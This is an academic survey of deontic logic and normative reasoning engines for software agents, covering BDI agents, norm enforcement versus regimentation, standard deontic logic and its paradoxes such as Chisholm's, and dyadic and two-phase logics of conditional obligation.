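# Deontic logics and normative reasoning engines in agent architectures

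## What an artificial agent needs in order to reason about norms

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. It took its modern form in the early 1950s as a branch of philosophical logic. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have built it into software so that a program can work out what it must and may do, and what follows once it has broken a rule. In this literature, a norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something, or that defines what counts as what. Those subject to a norm can break it. A normative reasoning engine is software that takes norms and facts and computes which obligations, permissions and violations follow from them.

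Obligation, permission and prohibition can each be defined in terms of either of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of a car you have borrowed from a friend and must return by noon. If O means "it is obligatory that", P "it is permitted that", F "it is forbidden that" and ¬ "not", and r stands for "you return the car by noon", then your duty is O r. This is equivalent to F ¬r (you are forbidden to fail to return it by noon) and to ¬P ¬r (you are not permitted to fail to). Most logicians start from O, then define F p as O ¬p and P p as ¬O ¬p. A proposition is optional if neither it nor its negation is obligatory, as with bringing the car back with a full battery. Every proposition is then exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional, provided that a proposition and its negation are never both obligatory, a condition that many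 later systems drop.

Deontic logic copies the older logic of necessity and possibility, in which "necessary" means "not possibly not". Most of the difficulty in giving norms to software starts with one difference between the two. Whatever is necessary is also true, but what is obligatory may not happen. For example, a car you are obliged to move by one o'clock may still be in your drive at that time.

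### Agents and the BDI cycle

A software agent is a program that operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, add from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition that an agent reacts to changes in its environment, takes the initiative, and interacts with other agents. A multi-agent system is an environment in which several agents pursue their goals side by side. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, count people among the agents, so a city street with driverless taxis, pedestrians and human drivers would be a multi-agent system.

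The best-known design for such programs is the BDI agent, named after its beliefs, desires and intentions, which are data structures in the program. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planning creatures, and its logical form to Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. Beliefs are the program's record of the world, which may be wrong. Desires are situations it has some reason to bring about, and they may be impossible or contradict one another. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg distinguish desires from goals, which the agent must be able to achieve together. Intentions are the plans or aims to which the agent has committed itself. They give its behaviour some stability because it does not reconsider every decision at every moment.

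*Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000) describes the loop that a BDI agent runs. Incoming observations change the agent's beliefs and enter a queue as events. The agent picks an event and searches its library for plans that respond to it. Each plan has a trigger, a condition under which it is usable, and a body of actions or subgoals. The agent chooses one of the usable plans, adds it to its intentions and carries out a step. Then it collects new events, drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve, and starts again. For example, a ride request might trigger a driverless taxi's plan that is usable only when the battery is sufficiently charged. If it is, the taxi adopts the plan and sets off. If the road ahead is closed, the taxi drops the plan and looks for another route.

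The scheme has outlasted the programming languages first used to implement it. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), agents built on generative models represent intentions as structured plans, queued calls to software tools, or workflows. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules in the surrounding architecture should determine which to adopt and when to revise them.

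### Why an agent's norms must be breakable

This loop contains no explicit norms, and for a long time few programmers saw a need for them. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) give the easy answer to why computer systems so rarely contain explicit norms, which is that a program already models ideal behaviour. It must never break the rules, just as it must never crash. If a bank's software rejects every transfer that would overdraw an account, the rule is already in the code, and a separate statement that customers ought not to overdraw would add nothing.

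Broersen and colleagues counter this with an argument from Dignum (1999), *Autonomous agents with norms*, that agents are autonomous and can therefore violate their obligations. Typically, an agent does so because it has a conflicting desire that is stronger than the obligation. Broersen and colleagues add that even an agent that ranks duties above desires may break an obligation because it has already committed itself to something else and does not reconsider. When two norms conflict, the agent has to violate one to follow the other. In all of these cases, the program needs to represent both that it ought to do something and that it is not doing it. A rule that exists only as a check in the code cannot represent both facts together.

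Boella and colleagues quote a 1993 complaint by John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa about the same gap in system specifications. Specifications usually ruled out illegal behaviour, so their writers could not state what should happen when behaviour that was "illegal but possible" occurred. For example, a library's lending system needs a rule about late books, but a specification that assumes every book comes back on time cannot include one.

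There are also practical reasons to keep norms out of an agent's fixed code. Dignum, Morley and colleagues point out that changing circumstances can make a norm obsolete, and that an agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms. An agent whose norms are written separately can replace one without rewriting the rest, and can reason about other agents' norms as well as its own.

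Slavkovik and colleagues concede that designers can list constraints for every situation in a small, controlled environment. A hard-coded rule is probably the better engineering there, but in other environments designers can't anticipate every situation. In one of their examples, a driverless taxi speeds in a 50 km/h zone because its passenger is having a medical emergency, and it expects the authority to waive the fine. In another, the taxi speeds on an empty road just to save time. Code that caps the speed at 50 km/h treats the two cases alike. More generally, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) argue in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* that an agent may do better to violate a norm that would otherwise keep it from achieving an important goal or complying with a more important norm.

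The designer of a multi-agent system can make norms effective through regimentation, which makes violation impossible, or enforcement, which leaves violation possible but attaches consequences to it. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with bringing the underlying distinction into this field, and remark that a constraint nobody can violate is more like a law of physics than a norm. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, illustrate the two approaches with a railway station. Gates that open only for ticket holders regiment the rule that passengers must have a ticket. Under enforcement, the station has no gates, so travellers can walk onto the platform without queuing, and the operator fines those it catches without a ticket.

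Regimentation guarantees compliance, even in cases where a sensible agent would have broken the rule. Enforcement only works if somebody can observe the violation. Some violations also cannot be prevented. As Noriega and colleagues point out, a bank can make sure that no account goes below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Software makes regimentation easy, and Slavkovik and colleagues worry that a society that moves its activities online may be tempted to turn all its norms into barriers. It would then lose the information that disobedience provides about bad rules.

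A system can enforce norms on agents that do not understand them. Dastani and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the agents in their system can reason about its norms; the system monitors their behaviour and imposes fines. An agent needs a representation of the norm to foresee a fine and to weigh the expected punishment against the disadvantages of obeying. Dignum, Morley and colleagues doubt that this calculation fully explains compliance even among people, who in a decent society also follow a general norm of honouring their obligations.

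### Possible worlds

To represent both a duty and its breach, an agent needs a notation in which the two do not contradict each other. The operators O, P and F provide one under their usual semantics. A possible world is a complete way things might be, with every proposition either true or false. A relation links each world to the worlds that are acceptable from its standpoint, meaning those where everything obligatory in the first world happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if true in at least one, and forbidden if true in none.

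In the borrowed car example, let c stand for "the battery is full when the car comes back or noon passes". The propositions r and c give four worlds, and only the two in which r is true are acceptable. O r is true because r holds in both acceptable worlds. A full battery is optional because c holds in only one of them. Now suppose the actual world is one of the unacceptable ones, with the car still in your drive. There ¬r is true, and O r is still true because it depends only on the acceptable worlds, which have not changed. The violation is the combination of O r and ¬r, which is logically consistent.

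The standard account also assumes that every world has at least one acceptable world, so O p and O ¬p cannot both hold, since p would have to be both true and false in that world. Some logics replace the division into acceptable and unacceptable worlds with a ranking from better to worse. Dignum, Morley and colleagues use several rankings, one for each source of obligations. Their agent cannot have contradictory obligations to the same person, but its obligations to different people can contradict each other.

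### Defeasible rules and extensions

A different tradition begins with defeasible rules, which yield their conclusions unless something defeats them. In the definition Broersen and colleagues give, the rule "if a, then b" applies to a set of conclusions if the set contains a and does not contain ¬b. The program starts with the observed facts, applies a rule, adds the conclusion and whatever follows from it logically, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. The consistent set at which it stops is called an extension.

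They borrow an example about a porch light. I asked my daughter to turn the light off, which is a reason to believe that it is off. It was on when I last saw it, which is a reason to believe that it is on. If the program applies the rule about my daughter first, "off" enters the set, and the other rule no longer applies because its conclusion contradicts "off". In the opposite order, the program concludes that the light is on. The rules therefore have two extensions, each of them coherent. A priority between the rules selects one extension. Broersen and colleagues number every rule and, among the applicable rules, apply the one with the lowest number.

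If I then go out and see that the light is off, "off" joins the starting facts and the rule for "on" cannot apply. The program can no longer draw a conclusion it might have drawn before it learned this fact. This never happens in classical logic, where new premises cannot remove conclusions. Norms often behave like the rules about the porch light. I ought to be honest and I ought to be polite, but sometimes an honest answer would be impolite. Treated as defeasible rules, the two duties produce one extension in which I am honest and another in which I am polite.

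### The jobs a formalism must do

Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) discuss fifteen challenges for deontic logic in multi-agent systems and do not regard the list as final. Five tasks matter most for an agent that has to act, and any formalism can fairly be judged on them.

An artificial agent has to work out what is obligatory in a given situation. Most norms are conditional, so the agent must derive its current duties from the rules and the present facts. The facts come as sensor readings or database entries, while the rules use terms such as "vehicles" and "residential streets", so the agent also needs further rules to determine which data count as instances of those terms.

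The formalism must also stay consistent and keep giving guidance after the agent has violated an obligation. If you were due to return a friend's car by noon and still have it at one o'clock, you can no longer meet that obligation, but you should now call your friend and return the car as soon as you can. Obligations that apply when another obligation has been violated are called contrary-to-duty obligations.

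An agent also has to handle *conflicts and exceptions*. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg describe a shopping agent that has to buy one copy of a book and ends up owing money for three: $40 to Amazon, $35 to eBay and $28 to a broker. The owner can spend $50, so the agent can pay only one seller. If it goes by the penalties for default, it should pay Amazon, which may charge a $10 cancellation fee. If it follows a convention that public commitments come first, it should pay eBay, where default would damage the owner's public reputation. If it wants to spend as little as possible, it should pay the broker, since $28 plus the fee is still less than $40. All three debts are genuine, and the agent needs some ordering to choose among them. In an exception, by contrast, the rule's stated condition holds but the usual duty does not arise.

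Permission is harder to formalise than it looks. Boella and colleagues observe that one can write obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but that this does not seem to work for permissions. A permission to open a file, for example, rules nothing out. Defining P as ¬O¬ captures only weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. An access-control system also needs strong permission, which a norm expressly grants or implies, because whether a file opens may depend on whether its owner has allowed it, even if nobody has forbidden it.

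Finally, norms must guide action. Dignum, Morley and colleagues argue that they should neither merely filter out forbidden goals nor turn directly into intentions. If norms were only a filter, the agent would always obey where it could, without ever deciding to. If every applicable norm became an intention, the agent would have no room for its other commitments. In their example, an academic department has a norm that staff attend the weekly seminar, but one member of staff is also obliged to make a telephone call at the same hour. The seminar norm still applies, but the call may take priority. A burdensome obligation may even lead an unscrupulous agent to plan how to evade it, for instance by leaving the country.

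## Standard deontic logic and its paradoxes, 1951 to 1984

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926, before the logic of acceptable worlds was developed. He had wanted to clarify "self-determination", a word in wide use in 1919, and decided that ethics first needed an axiomatic account of "ought". His account had a fatal flaw, which *Mally's Deontic Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari, 2026) traces to particular axioms.

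Mally built on ordinary propositional logic, in which "if A then B", written A → B, is true whenever A is false or B is true, even if A has nothing to do with B. Logicians call this the material conditional, and much of the later trouble in deontic logic comes from it. Mally's first axiom is that if A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C. In symbols, A → O B and B → C together give A → O C. The axiom can give unacceptable results when B → C is true for reasons unrelated to the obligation. For example, if a thief ought to go to jail, and he is so ill that jail will kill him, the axiom implies that he ought to die.

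Together with the first axiom, two more of Mally's axioms make "A is obligatory" equivalent to "A". One is that something, U, is unconditionally obligatory. The other is that U does not require its own negation. If A is true, then U → A is true, and A → O U is true because O U is. The first axiom then gives A → O A, so every fact is obligatory. Conversely, if A were obligatory but false, U → O A would be true because O A is true, and A → ¬U would be true because A is false. The first axiom would then give U → O ¬U, so U would require its own negation, which Mally had ruled out. Hence whatever is obligatory is also the case. Karl Menger pointed this out in 1939 and remarked that one could insert or cancel Mally's sign for "ought" anywhere in a formula.

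Lokhorst and colleagues describe a small repair that limits the first axiom to cases where logic alone guarantees that B implies C. The sick thief example is then no longer a problem, because only a medical fact connects jail with death. The repair also drops an axiom that made "if A, then B ought to be the case" equivalent to "it ought to be the case that if A then B". The result is equivalent to what logicians now call standard deontic logic, or SDL.

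### From von Wright's acts to SDL

SDL descends from a different system, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright presented in *Deontic Logic* (1951). He took permission as the basic notion and applied P and O to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than to propositions. He assumed that you may do A or B if and only if you may do at least one of them, and that for any act, either the act or its omission is permitted. The second principle excludes acts that are both obligatory and forbidden. His only argument for it was that we seem unwilling to call an act both. Given these principles, truth tables can decide whether a formula of the system is a logical truth.

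Later logicians applied O to propositions and added a rule that von Wright had rejected, under which every logical truth is obligatory. SDL, in the usual presentation, consists of propositional logic (including modus ponens, the step from p and p → q to q) together with two axioms and a rule:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
- D: O p → ¬O ¬p
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem.

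SDL defines P and F in terms of O in the usual way. The system's other name, KD, comes from its axioms.

In the semantics, the acceptable worlds are called ideal worlds, and O p is true when p holds in all of them. K is then valid because if p → q and p both hold in every ideal world, so does q. Necessitation is valid because a theorem holds in every world. D expresses the assumption that there is at least one ideal world. Necessitation has the odd result that it is obligatory that it rains or does not rain, even in a universe with no one to have obligations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few logicians have seriously defended this result. Logicians mostly accept it because it makes SDL part of a well-studied family of modal logics.

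The paradoxes depend mainly on two consequences of these principles. The first, inheritance, is that if p → q is a theorem, then so is O p → O q. Necessitation takes p → q to O(p → q), and K then gives O p → O q. The second, aggregation, is that O p and O q together imply O(p ∧ q), where ∧ means "and". Both are obvious from the ideal worlds. If p holds in all of them, so does everything that p entails, and if p and q each hold in all of them, so does p ∧ q.

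### What an obligation entails

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published an objection to inheritance in 1941, before SDL existed. Let m stand for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn the letter", and write ∨ for "or". Since m → (m ∨ b) is a theorem of propositional logic, inheritance gives O m → O(m ∨ b). If you ought to mail the letter, you ought to mail it or burn it, and you could apparently fulfil this second duty by burning the letter. In *Directives and Norms* (1968), Ross nevertheless held that deontic logic is possible even though norms have no truth values.

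Many logicians do not count the letter example against SDL. In every ideal world you mail the letter, so in every ideal world you mail it or burn it. O(m ∨ b) describes the same worlds less specifically. O m remains in force, and burning the letter violates it. On this view, the inference sounds odd because of how people use the word "or". If I tell you to mail the letter or burn it, you will assume the choice is yours, and I would not say it that way if I knew you had to mail it.

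The use of "or" in permissions gives some support to this diagnosis. In a later paper, *Deontic Logics*, von Wright observed that "you may work or relax" normally gives someone permission to do either, although in the standard systems P(p ∨ q) does not entail P p and P q. Adding that entailment to SDL would make a single permission permit everything. If p is permitted, then by inheritance p ∨ q is permitted for any q, and the new principle would make q permitted as well. So the "or" used to offer a choice differs from the logician's "or", and SDL contains only the latter.

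I take it, then, that the letter shows less about obligation than about English.

The warning still matters for programmers, because an agent that picked O(m ∨ b) from a list of derived obligations and planned to satisfy only that one might burn the letter.

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958) also depends on inheritance, but it contains no "or". Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed. Let s stand for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "someone has robbed Smith". Jones helps the robbed Smith exactly when s and r are both true, so the duty appears to be O(s ∧ r). Since (s ∧ r) → r is a theorem, inheritance gives O r, which means that someone ought to have robbed Smith. The obvious reply is that the robbery is a fact about the situation and not part of the duty, so the right formula is r ∧ O s, which does not imply O r. Other defenders of inheritance treat the example as a conditional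 obligation, under which Jones ought to help if someone has robbed Smith.

James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer (1984) rules out the first reply. Let k stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently". The law forbids the murder (O ¬k) but requires that if Smith does murder Jones, he does it gently (k → O g). Smith does murder Jones (k). Modus ponens yields O g. A gentle murder is a murder, so g → k is a logical truth, and inheritance yields O k, which means that Smith ought to murder Jones. By D, O k excludes O ¬k, the first premise. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) reports that Forrester thought the adverb blocks any solution like the one for the robbery. Jones still has an act to perform if the robbery is removed from "Jones helps the robbed Smith", but removing the murder from "Smith murders Jones gently" leaves no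 act to be gentle.

So either inheritance fails or the second premise does not allow modus ponens. Robinson (1986), in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, puts the operator in front of the whole premise, as O(k → g). Then k no longer yields O g, and the contradiction disappears. But O(k → g) already follows from O ¬k by inheritance, since k → g is true wherever k is false, so the rule about gentleness adds nothing. O(k → ¬g), by which a murderer ought to murder brutally, follows in the same way. Rejecting inheritance outright is also a problem, because an agent that ought to lock the door and switch off the lights could no longer conclude that it ought to lock the door.

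The example is lurid, but laws with this structure are common. *Arguing from Facts to Duties and Conversely* (2002) cites international law, which forbids states to resort to war but also specifies how they must fight if they do.

### Jones and his neighbours

Von Wright's system had one device for conditional duties. Doing A "commits" you to doing B if O(A → B) holds, as giving a promise commits you to keeping it. The device breaks down when A is forbidden. If O ¬A holds, then by inheritance O(A → B) holds for every B, so a forbidden act commits you to everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* trace this difficulty to Prior in 1954 and call it a forerunner of the paradox that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Chisholm's example consists of four sentences. With h for "Jones helps" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", the most natural way to write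 them in SDL is:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O h.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(h → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬h → O ¬t.
4. He does not go: ¬h.

The story is plausible, and none of the four sentences follows from the others. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies when Jones neglects the duty stated in the first.

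The four formulas are inconsistent, although the sentences they formalize could all be true. By K, O(h → t) gives O h → O t. Together with O h, this gives O t, so Jones ought to tell them. But ¬h → O ¬t and ¬h give O ¬t by modus ponens, so Jones ought not to tell them. By D, O t implies ¬O ¬t, which contradicts O ¬t.

The formula derived in Ross's letter example can be defended as true but misleading to say. No similar defence works here, because O t and O ¬t contradict each other and cannot both be true. The cases also differ in practice, since someone who mails the letter satisfies both O m and O(m ∨ b), whereas Jones cannot satisfy both O t and O ¬t, whether he tells or not.

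The contradiction may come from the translation, which puts O in front of the whole conditional in the second sentence but inside it in the third. Rewriting the third sentence as O(¬h → ¬t) removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from O h alone. Jones helps in every ideal world, so ¬h is false there and ¬h → ¬t is automatically true. O(¬h → t) is true for the same reason, so the new formula gives Jones no reason to keep quiet if he stays at home.

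If we instead put O inside the conditional both times, the second sentence becomes h → O t. This follows from the fourth sentence, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true. Jones's staying at home would then imply that he ought to tell them if he goes, and also that he ought not to tell them if he goes. In the English, neither duty follows from his staying at home. Writing both sentences in their alternative forms at once makes both redundant.

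### Two ways to detach a duty

Each half of Chisholm's derivation extracts an unconditional obligation from a conditional one, a step logicians call detachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* uses the two halves to distinguish two principles. Under factual detachment, an obligation follows from a conditional obligation and the fact that its condition holds. For example, "if Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them" and "Jones does not go" imply "Jones ought not to tell them". Under deontic detachment, an obligation follows from a conditional obligation and the obligation that its condition hold. Thus "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them" and "Jones ought to go" imply "Jones ought to tell them".

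In SDL, p → O q allows factual detachment but not deontic detachment, and O(p → q) allows the reverse. Strengthening O(p → q) to allow both would bring back Mally's collapse, in which p and O p are equivalent. Since p → p is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → p), and factual detachment would then turn any fact p into O p. Conversely, suppose that O p holds and p is false. O p is equivalent to O(¬p → ⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction, because p and ¬p → ⊥ are true in the same worlds. From this and ¬p, factual detachment would yield O ⊥. SDL rules out O ⊥ because no contradiction holds in an ideal world, so O p would imply p.

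Both principles seem right in ordinary cases, and logicians disagree about which to keep. Those who favour factual detachment say that the first two sentences only describe what Jones would do ideally, so they give him no actual duty to tell anyone, since he is not going. But factual detachment has an uncomfortable result in the murder case. If Smith will murder Jones but could still refrain, it implies that Smith has a duty to murder him gently, although he ought not to murder him at all. Those who favour deontic detachment reply that neglecting one duty cannot release Jones from another that depends on it. They have to explain what a contrary-to-duty rule is for if its condition can be met without creating a duty. Most attempts to answer start from a conditional obligation operator that cannot be defined using O and the material conditional.

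### Living with the contradiction

Dropping D blocks the contradiction but does not rescue Chisholm's set. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that O t and O ¬t are still derivable without D, so Jones would still face a dilemma that is not in the original story. There may be independent reasons to drop D. If I promise one friend that I will meet Jones and another that I will not, I seem to have two duties that cannot both be met, and D does not allow for that.

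The conflict between O t and O ¬t also makes every other proposition obligatory. For any proposition q, the formula t → (¬t → q) is a theorem, since t and ¬t together imply anything. Necessitation gives O(t → (¬t → q)), and applying K twice, with O t and O ¬t, gives O q. Logicians call this deontic explosion. If Jones has one pair of conflicting duties, he ought to help his neighbours, ought not to help them, and ought to set fire to their house. In terms of worlds, as *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) observes, O t and O ¬t can both be true only if there are no ideal worlds. Every obligation is then true, because there is no ideal world in which it is unmet, and nothing is permitted, because a permission needs at least one ideal world.

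Logicians have stopped the explosion by weakening further principles. Some give up aggregation, some restrict inheritance, and some change the underlying logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. These changes also block reasoning unrelated to the conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, I have made the incompatible promises about Jones, and I also ought to visit Tom and, if I visit him, to hand him a letter. Under all three approaches, I can no longer conclude that I ought to hand over the letter. More recent "adaptive" logics avoid much of this loss by suspending a principle only for the obligations that conflict.

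Another problem remains even without D. Suppose you promise to help a friend. You ought to keep the promise, and if you do not, you ought to apologise. You break it. Factual detachment gives a duty to apologise, the duty to keep the promise still stands, and aggregation combines the two, so you ought to keep your promise and apologise for breaking it. This is known as the pragmatic oddity. No sensible adviser would tell you to do both, but the conclusion is consistent in SDL because the formulas do not record that the apology is for a broken promise.

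Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot (1996) gave an example of the same problem that involves no promises. In a housing community, there must be no dog, but if there is one, there must be a warning sign. Someone keeps a dog, and it follows that there ought to be no dog and a sign warning of it. Putting O inside both conditionals does not prevent this kind of result. It makes Chisholm's set consistent but still yields O(h ∧ ¬t), so Jones ought to go and help without telling anyone that he is coming.

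These paradoxes can make a program fail when guidance is most needed. Suppose you must return the car by noon and your friend is in a meeting. You ought to phone if you don't return the car on time, and you ought not to phone if you do. At eleven o'clock, an SDL reasoner that encodes these rules as Chisholm's set suggests concludes that you ought to return the car and not phone. At noon the car is still in your drive, and this fact is added to the program's database. The program can now derive both that you ought to phone and that you ought not to. From this contradiction it can derive any other statement, such as that you ought to sell the car.

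The other encodings keep the program consistent but lead it to poor conclusions. With O in front of both conditionals, it still concludes after noon that you ought not to phone, because you don't phone in the ideal worlds. With O inside both, it does conclude that you ought to phone about the delay, but also that you ought to have the car back by noon. This version also cannot determine at eleven o'clock whether an on-time return would call for a phone call, because it can apply the rule for on-time returns only once the car is back.

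## Conditional, timed and agent-relative obligation in modal logic, 1967 to 2002

*Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis, 2000) reprints a 1974 paper that opens with the example of a robbery. Nobody ought to rob you, so it ought not to happen that someone robs you and someone else then helps you. But once you have been robbed, someone ought to help you. SDL has trouble with this duty to help because it divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, and every world with the robbery is non-ideal whether or not you get help. Lewis, like several other logicians of the time, instead ranked worlds from better to worse. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and in the best of those that remain, someone helps you.

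### Ranking the possible worlds

Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, traces the formal version of this idea to Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969. Lewis and Lennart Åqvist developed it further. Logicians call the result dyadic deontic logic because its obligation operator takes two propositions. O(B|A) means "B is obligatory, given A", and is true when B is true in all the best worlds among those where A is true. The unconditional O B is the special case in which A is a logical truth, so every world counts.

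Chisholm's story about Jones and his neighbours needs four worlds, which we can rank from best to worst:

1. Jones helps and tells them he is coming (h, t).
2. He neither helps nor tells them (¬h, ¬t).
3. He helps without telling them (h, ¬t).
4. He tells them and stays at home (¬h, t).

Parent's model has the same worlds at the top and bottom, and the order of the middle two doesn't affect the argument. O h is true because Jones helps in the best world. O(t|h) is true because he tells them in the better of the two worlds where he helps. O(¬t|¬h) is true because he keeps quiet in the better of the two worlds where he stays at home. If the actual world is the second or the fourth, ¬h is also true, so the four sentences are consistent. The two conditional sentences are no longer redundant, as they were in some SDL translations. Swapping the second and fourth worlds makes O(¬t|¬h) false but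 leaves O h true, and swapping the first and third makes O(t|h) false but leaves ¬h true.

In this model O t is true, because Jones tells them in the best world. The fact ¬h and the conditional duty O(¬t|¬h) therefore do not yield O ¬t. The logic avoids the contradiction because this inference, factual detachment, fails. Deontic detachment still holds, because if the best worlds overall are all h-worlds, they are also the best h-worlds, so whatever is obligatory given h is obligatory unconditionally.

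If Jones stays at home, his unconditional duties are still to help and to tell, and carrying out only the second puts him in the worst of the four worlds. To get better advice, he has to look up what is obligatory given ¬h. A program that always used all the available facts as the condition would miss his violation, because O(¬h|¬h) is true in every such model. The best worlds in which Jones stays at home are worlds in which he stays at home, so given all the facts, he ought to do exactly what he is doing. The program therefore needs a way to choose which facts to take as given, and the ranking does not provide one.

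### Carrying duties over into a violation

Besides factual detachment, a dyadic logic must also give up freely adding details to the condition of a duty. Normally we can add them. If Smith ought not to kill Jones, he ought not to kill him in the morning either. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) uses a short derivation to show how this can fail. O h and O(t|h) together give O(h ∧ t), which we can weaken to O t. Adding ¬h to the condition gives O(t|¬h), which clashes with O(¬t|¬h). Allowing the step only when the duty is compatible with the new condition does not help, because t is compatible with ¬h, since Jones can tell his neighbours that he is coming and stay at home.

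If the ranking is transitive and any two worlds are comparable, a restricted principle still holds. Parent describes it as the rule that doing something permitted has no effect on our other obligations. For example, if Smith may be out in the morning, his duty not to kill Jones holds in the morning too. The restriction matters most after a violation, because the agent has then done something that is not permitted. Suppose that Jones also ought to pay his rent. It does not follow from this and the Chisholm set that he ought to pay it given that he has failed to help his neighbours. That conclusion needs a further premise, and so does the corresponding one for each other unrelated duty and possible violation.

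Van der Torre and Tan avoid this problem by controlling the order of the steps. Their logic has two obligation operators, one for each phase of a derivation. In the first phase, a reasoner may add compatible details to conditions and combine duties. In the second, it may weaken duties but can no longer add details to their conditions. The duty to pay rent is a premise, so it carries over to the case where Jones stays at home. O t only appears after weakening, when the reasoner can no longer add ¬h to its condition. I think this improves on the plain ranking for an agent that has to keep working after a breach.

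Exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose a driverless taxi must keep out of the bus lane, but must use it if a police officer waves it in. If b stands for "the taxi uses the bus lane" and w for "the officer waves it in", the rules are O ¬b and O(b|w). If one of the best worlds contained the officer's signal, it would also be one of the best w-worlds, so the taxi would be both in the bus lane and out of it. Hence no best world contains the signal, and the logic implies that the officer ought not to give it. A single ranking therefore treats the exception like a misfortune or a violation. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a second ranking, by how normal the worlds are, so that the signal can be unusual without being bad. To test O(B|A), one compares only the most normal A-worlds where B holds with the most normal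 A-worlds where it does not.

The definition of O(B|A) also assumes that there are best A-worlds. If there are none, deontic explosion returns, with every B obligatory given A. This can happen when two worlds are incomparable, for instance because nobody has ranked two conflicting duties. Parent distinguishes two meanings of "best" that give different results in this case. Neither world qualifies if a best world must be at least as good as every other, but if it is enough that no other world is strictly better, both qualify and the agent may choose between them. Worlds might also get better without end, so that none is best. Lewis allows for this by making B obligatory given A when some A-world where B holds ranks above every A-world where B doesn't. This avoids the explosion, but in his example of an endless series there is no world in which all the duties are met.

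Theorem provers can work with these logics. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) presents a proof calculus for E, the weakest known system in the family, and uses it to generate formal explanations of a contrary-to-duty paradox.

### Ideal and actual obligations

The dyadic logicians had still not explained when a conditional duty becomes unconditional. Van Eck posed the problem as a dilemma in 1982, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is hard to take a conditional duty seriously if it can never produce an unconditional one, but if it always does so when its condition is true, the contradictions return.

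One response is to distinguish several kinds of obligation, as Åqvist did in 1967. José Carmo and Andrew Jones worked out an elaborate version in 2002, which starts with two senses in which a fact can be fixed. A fact is actually fixed if it is unalterable given, among other things, what the agents have decided. It is fixed in a stronger sense if it would have been unalterable whatever they had decided. A conditional duty O(B|A) yields an actual obligation to bring about B if A is actually fixed and both B and ¬B are still actually possible. It yields an ideal obligation if A is fixed in the stronger sense and both B and ¬B are possible in the corresponding sense.

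If Jones has decided to stay at home, his staying is actually fixed, although he could have decided otherwise. Ideally he ought to help and tell, and actually he ought not to tell. These obligations are consistent because they use different operators. His decision rules out helping, so he has no actual obligation to help, and the logic does not imply that he ought to go and help without announcing himself. It also represents his violation as an ideal obligation to help combined with the fact that he does not help.

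Carmo and Jones also set out what any adequate solution should achieve. Their nine conditions come to this:

- The formalised sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others.
- The two conditional sentences have the same logical form, and the form of each sentence does not depend on which others accompany it.
- One can derive both ideal and actual obligations, and can express that someone has violated an obligation.
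- The pragmatic oddity of the broken promise does not follow.
- The solution also works for examples that involve no action and no passage of time.

In plain dyadic logic, Jones has no actual obligation to keep quiet, so the logic does not meet the third requirement. Carmo and Jones's own system meets all nine.

The encyclopedia's objection is that it is unclear whether ideal or actual obligations should guide action. Jones cannot follow both, because he would have to help and tell while also not telling. If neither kind guides him, the logic gives no practical advice, and if only ideal obligations do, the actual ones have no purpose. If only actual obligations guide him, his decision not to go has freed him from the duty to help, even though he can still change his mind. But people cannot get rid of their duties just by deciding to neglect them.

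This would be a serious fault in a BDI agent, whose intentions are decisions of this kind. If the agent has borrowed a car due back at noon and intends to keep it until the evening, then at eleven o'clock its actual obligation is to phone the owner about the delay. Returning the car on time is only an ideal obligation, although there is still an hour left. A programmer could make the agent follow ideal obligations until the deadline and actual ones afterwards, but then the time would mostly determine which obligations it follows.

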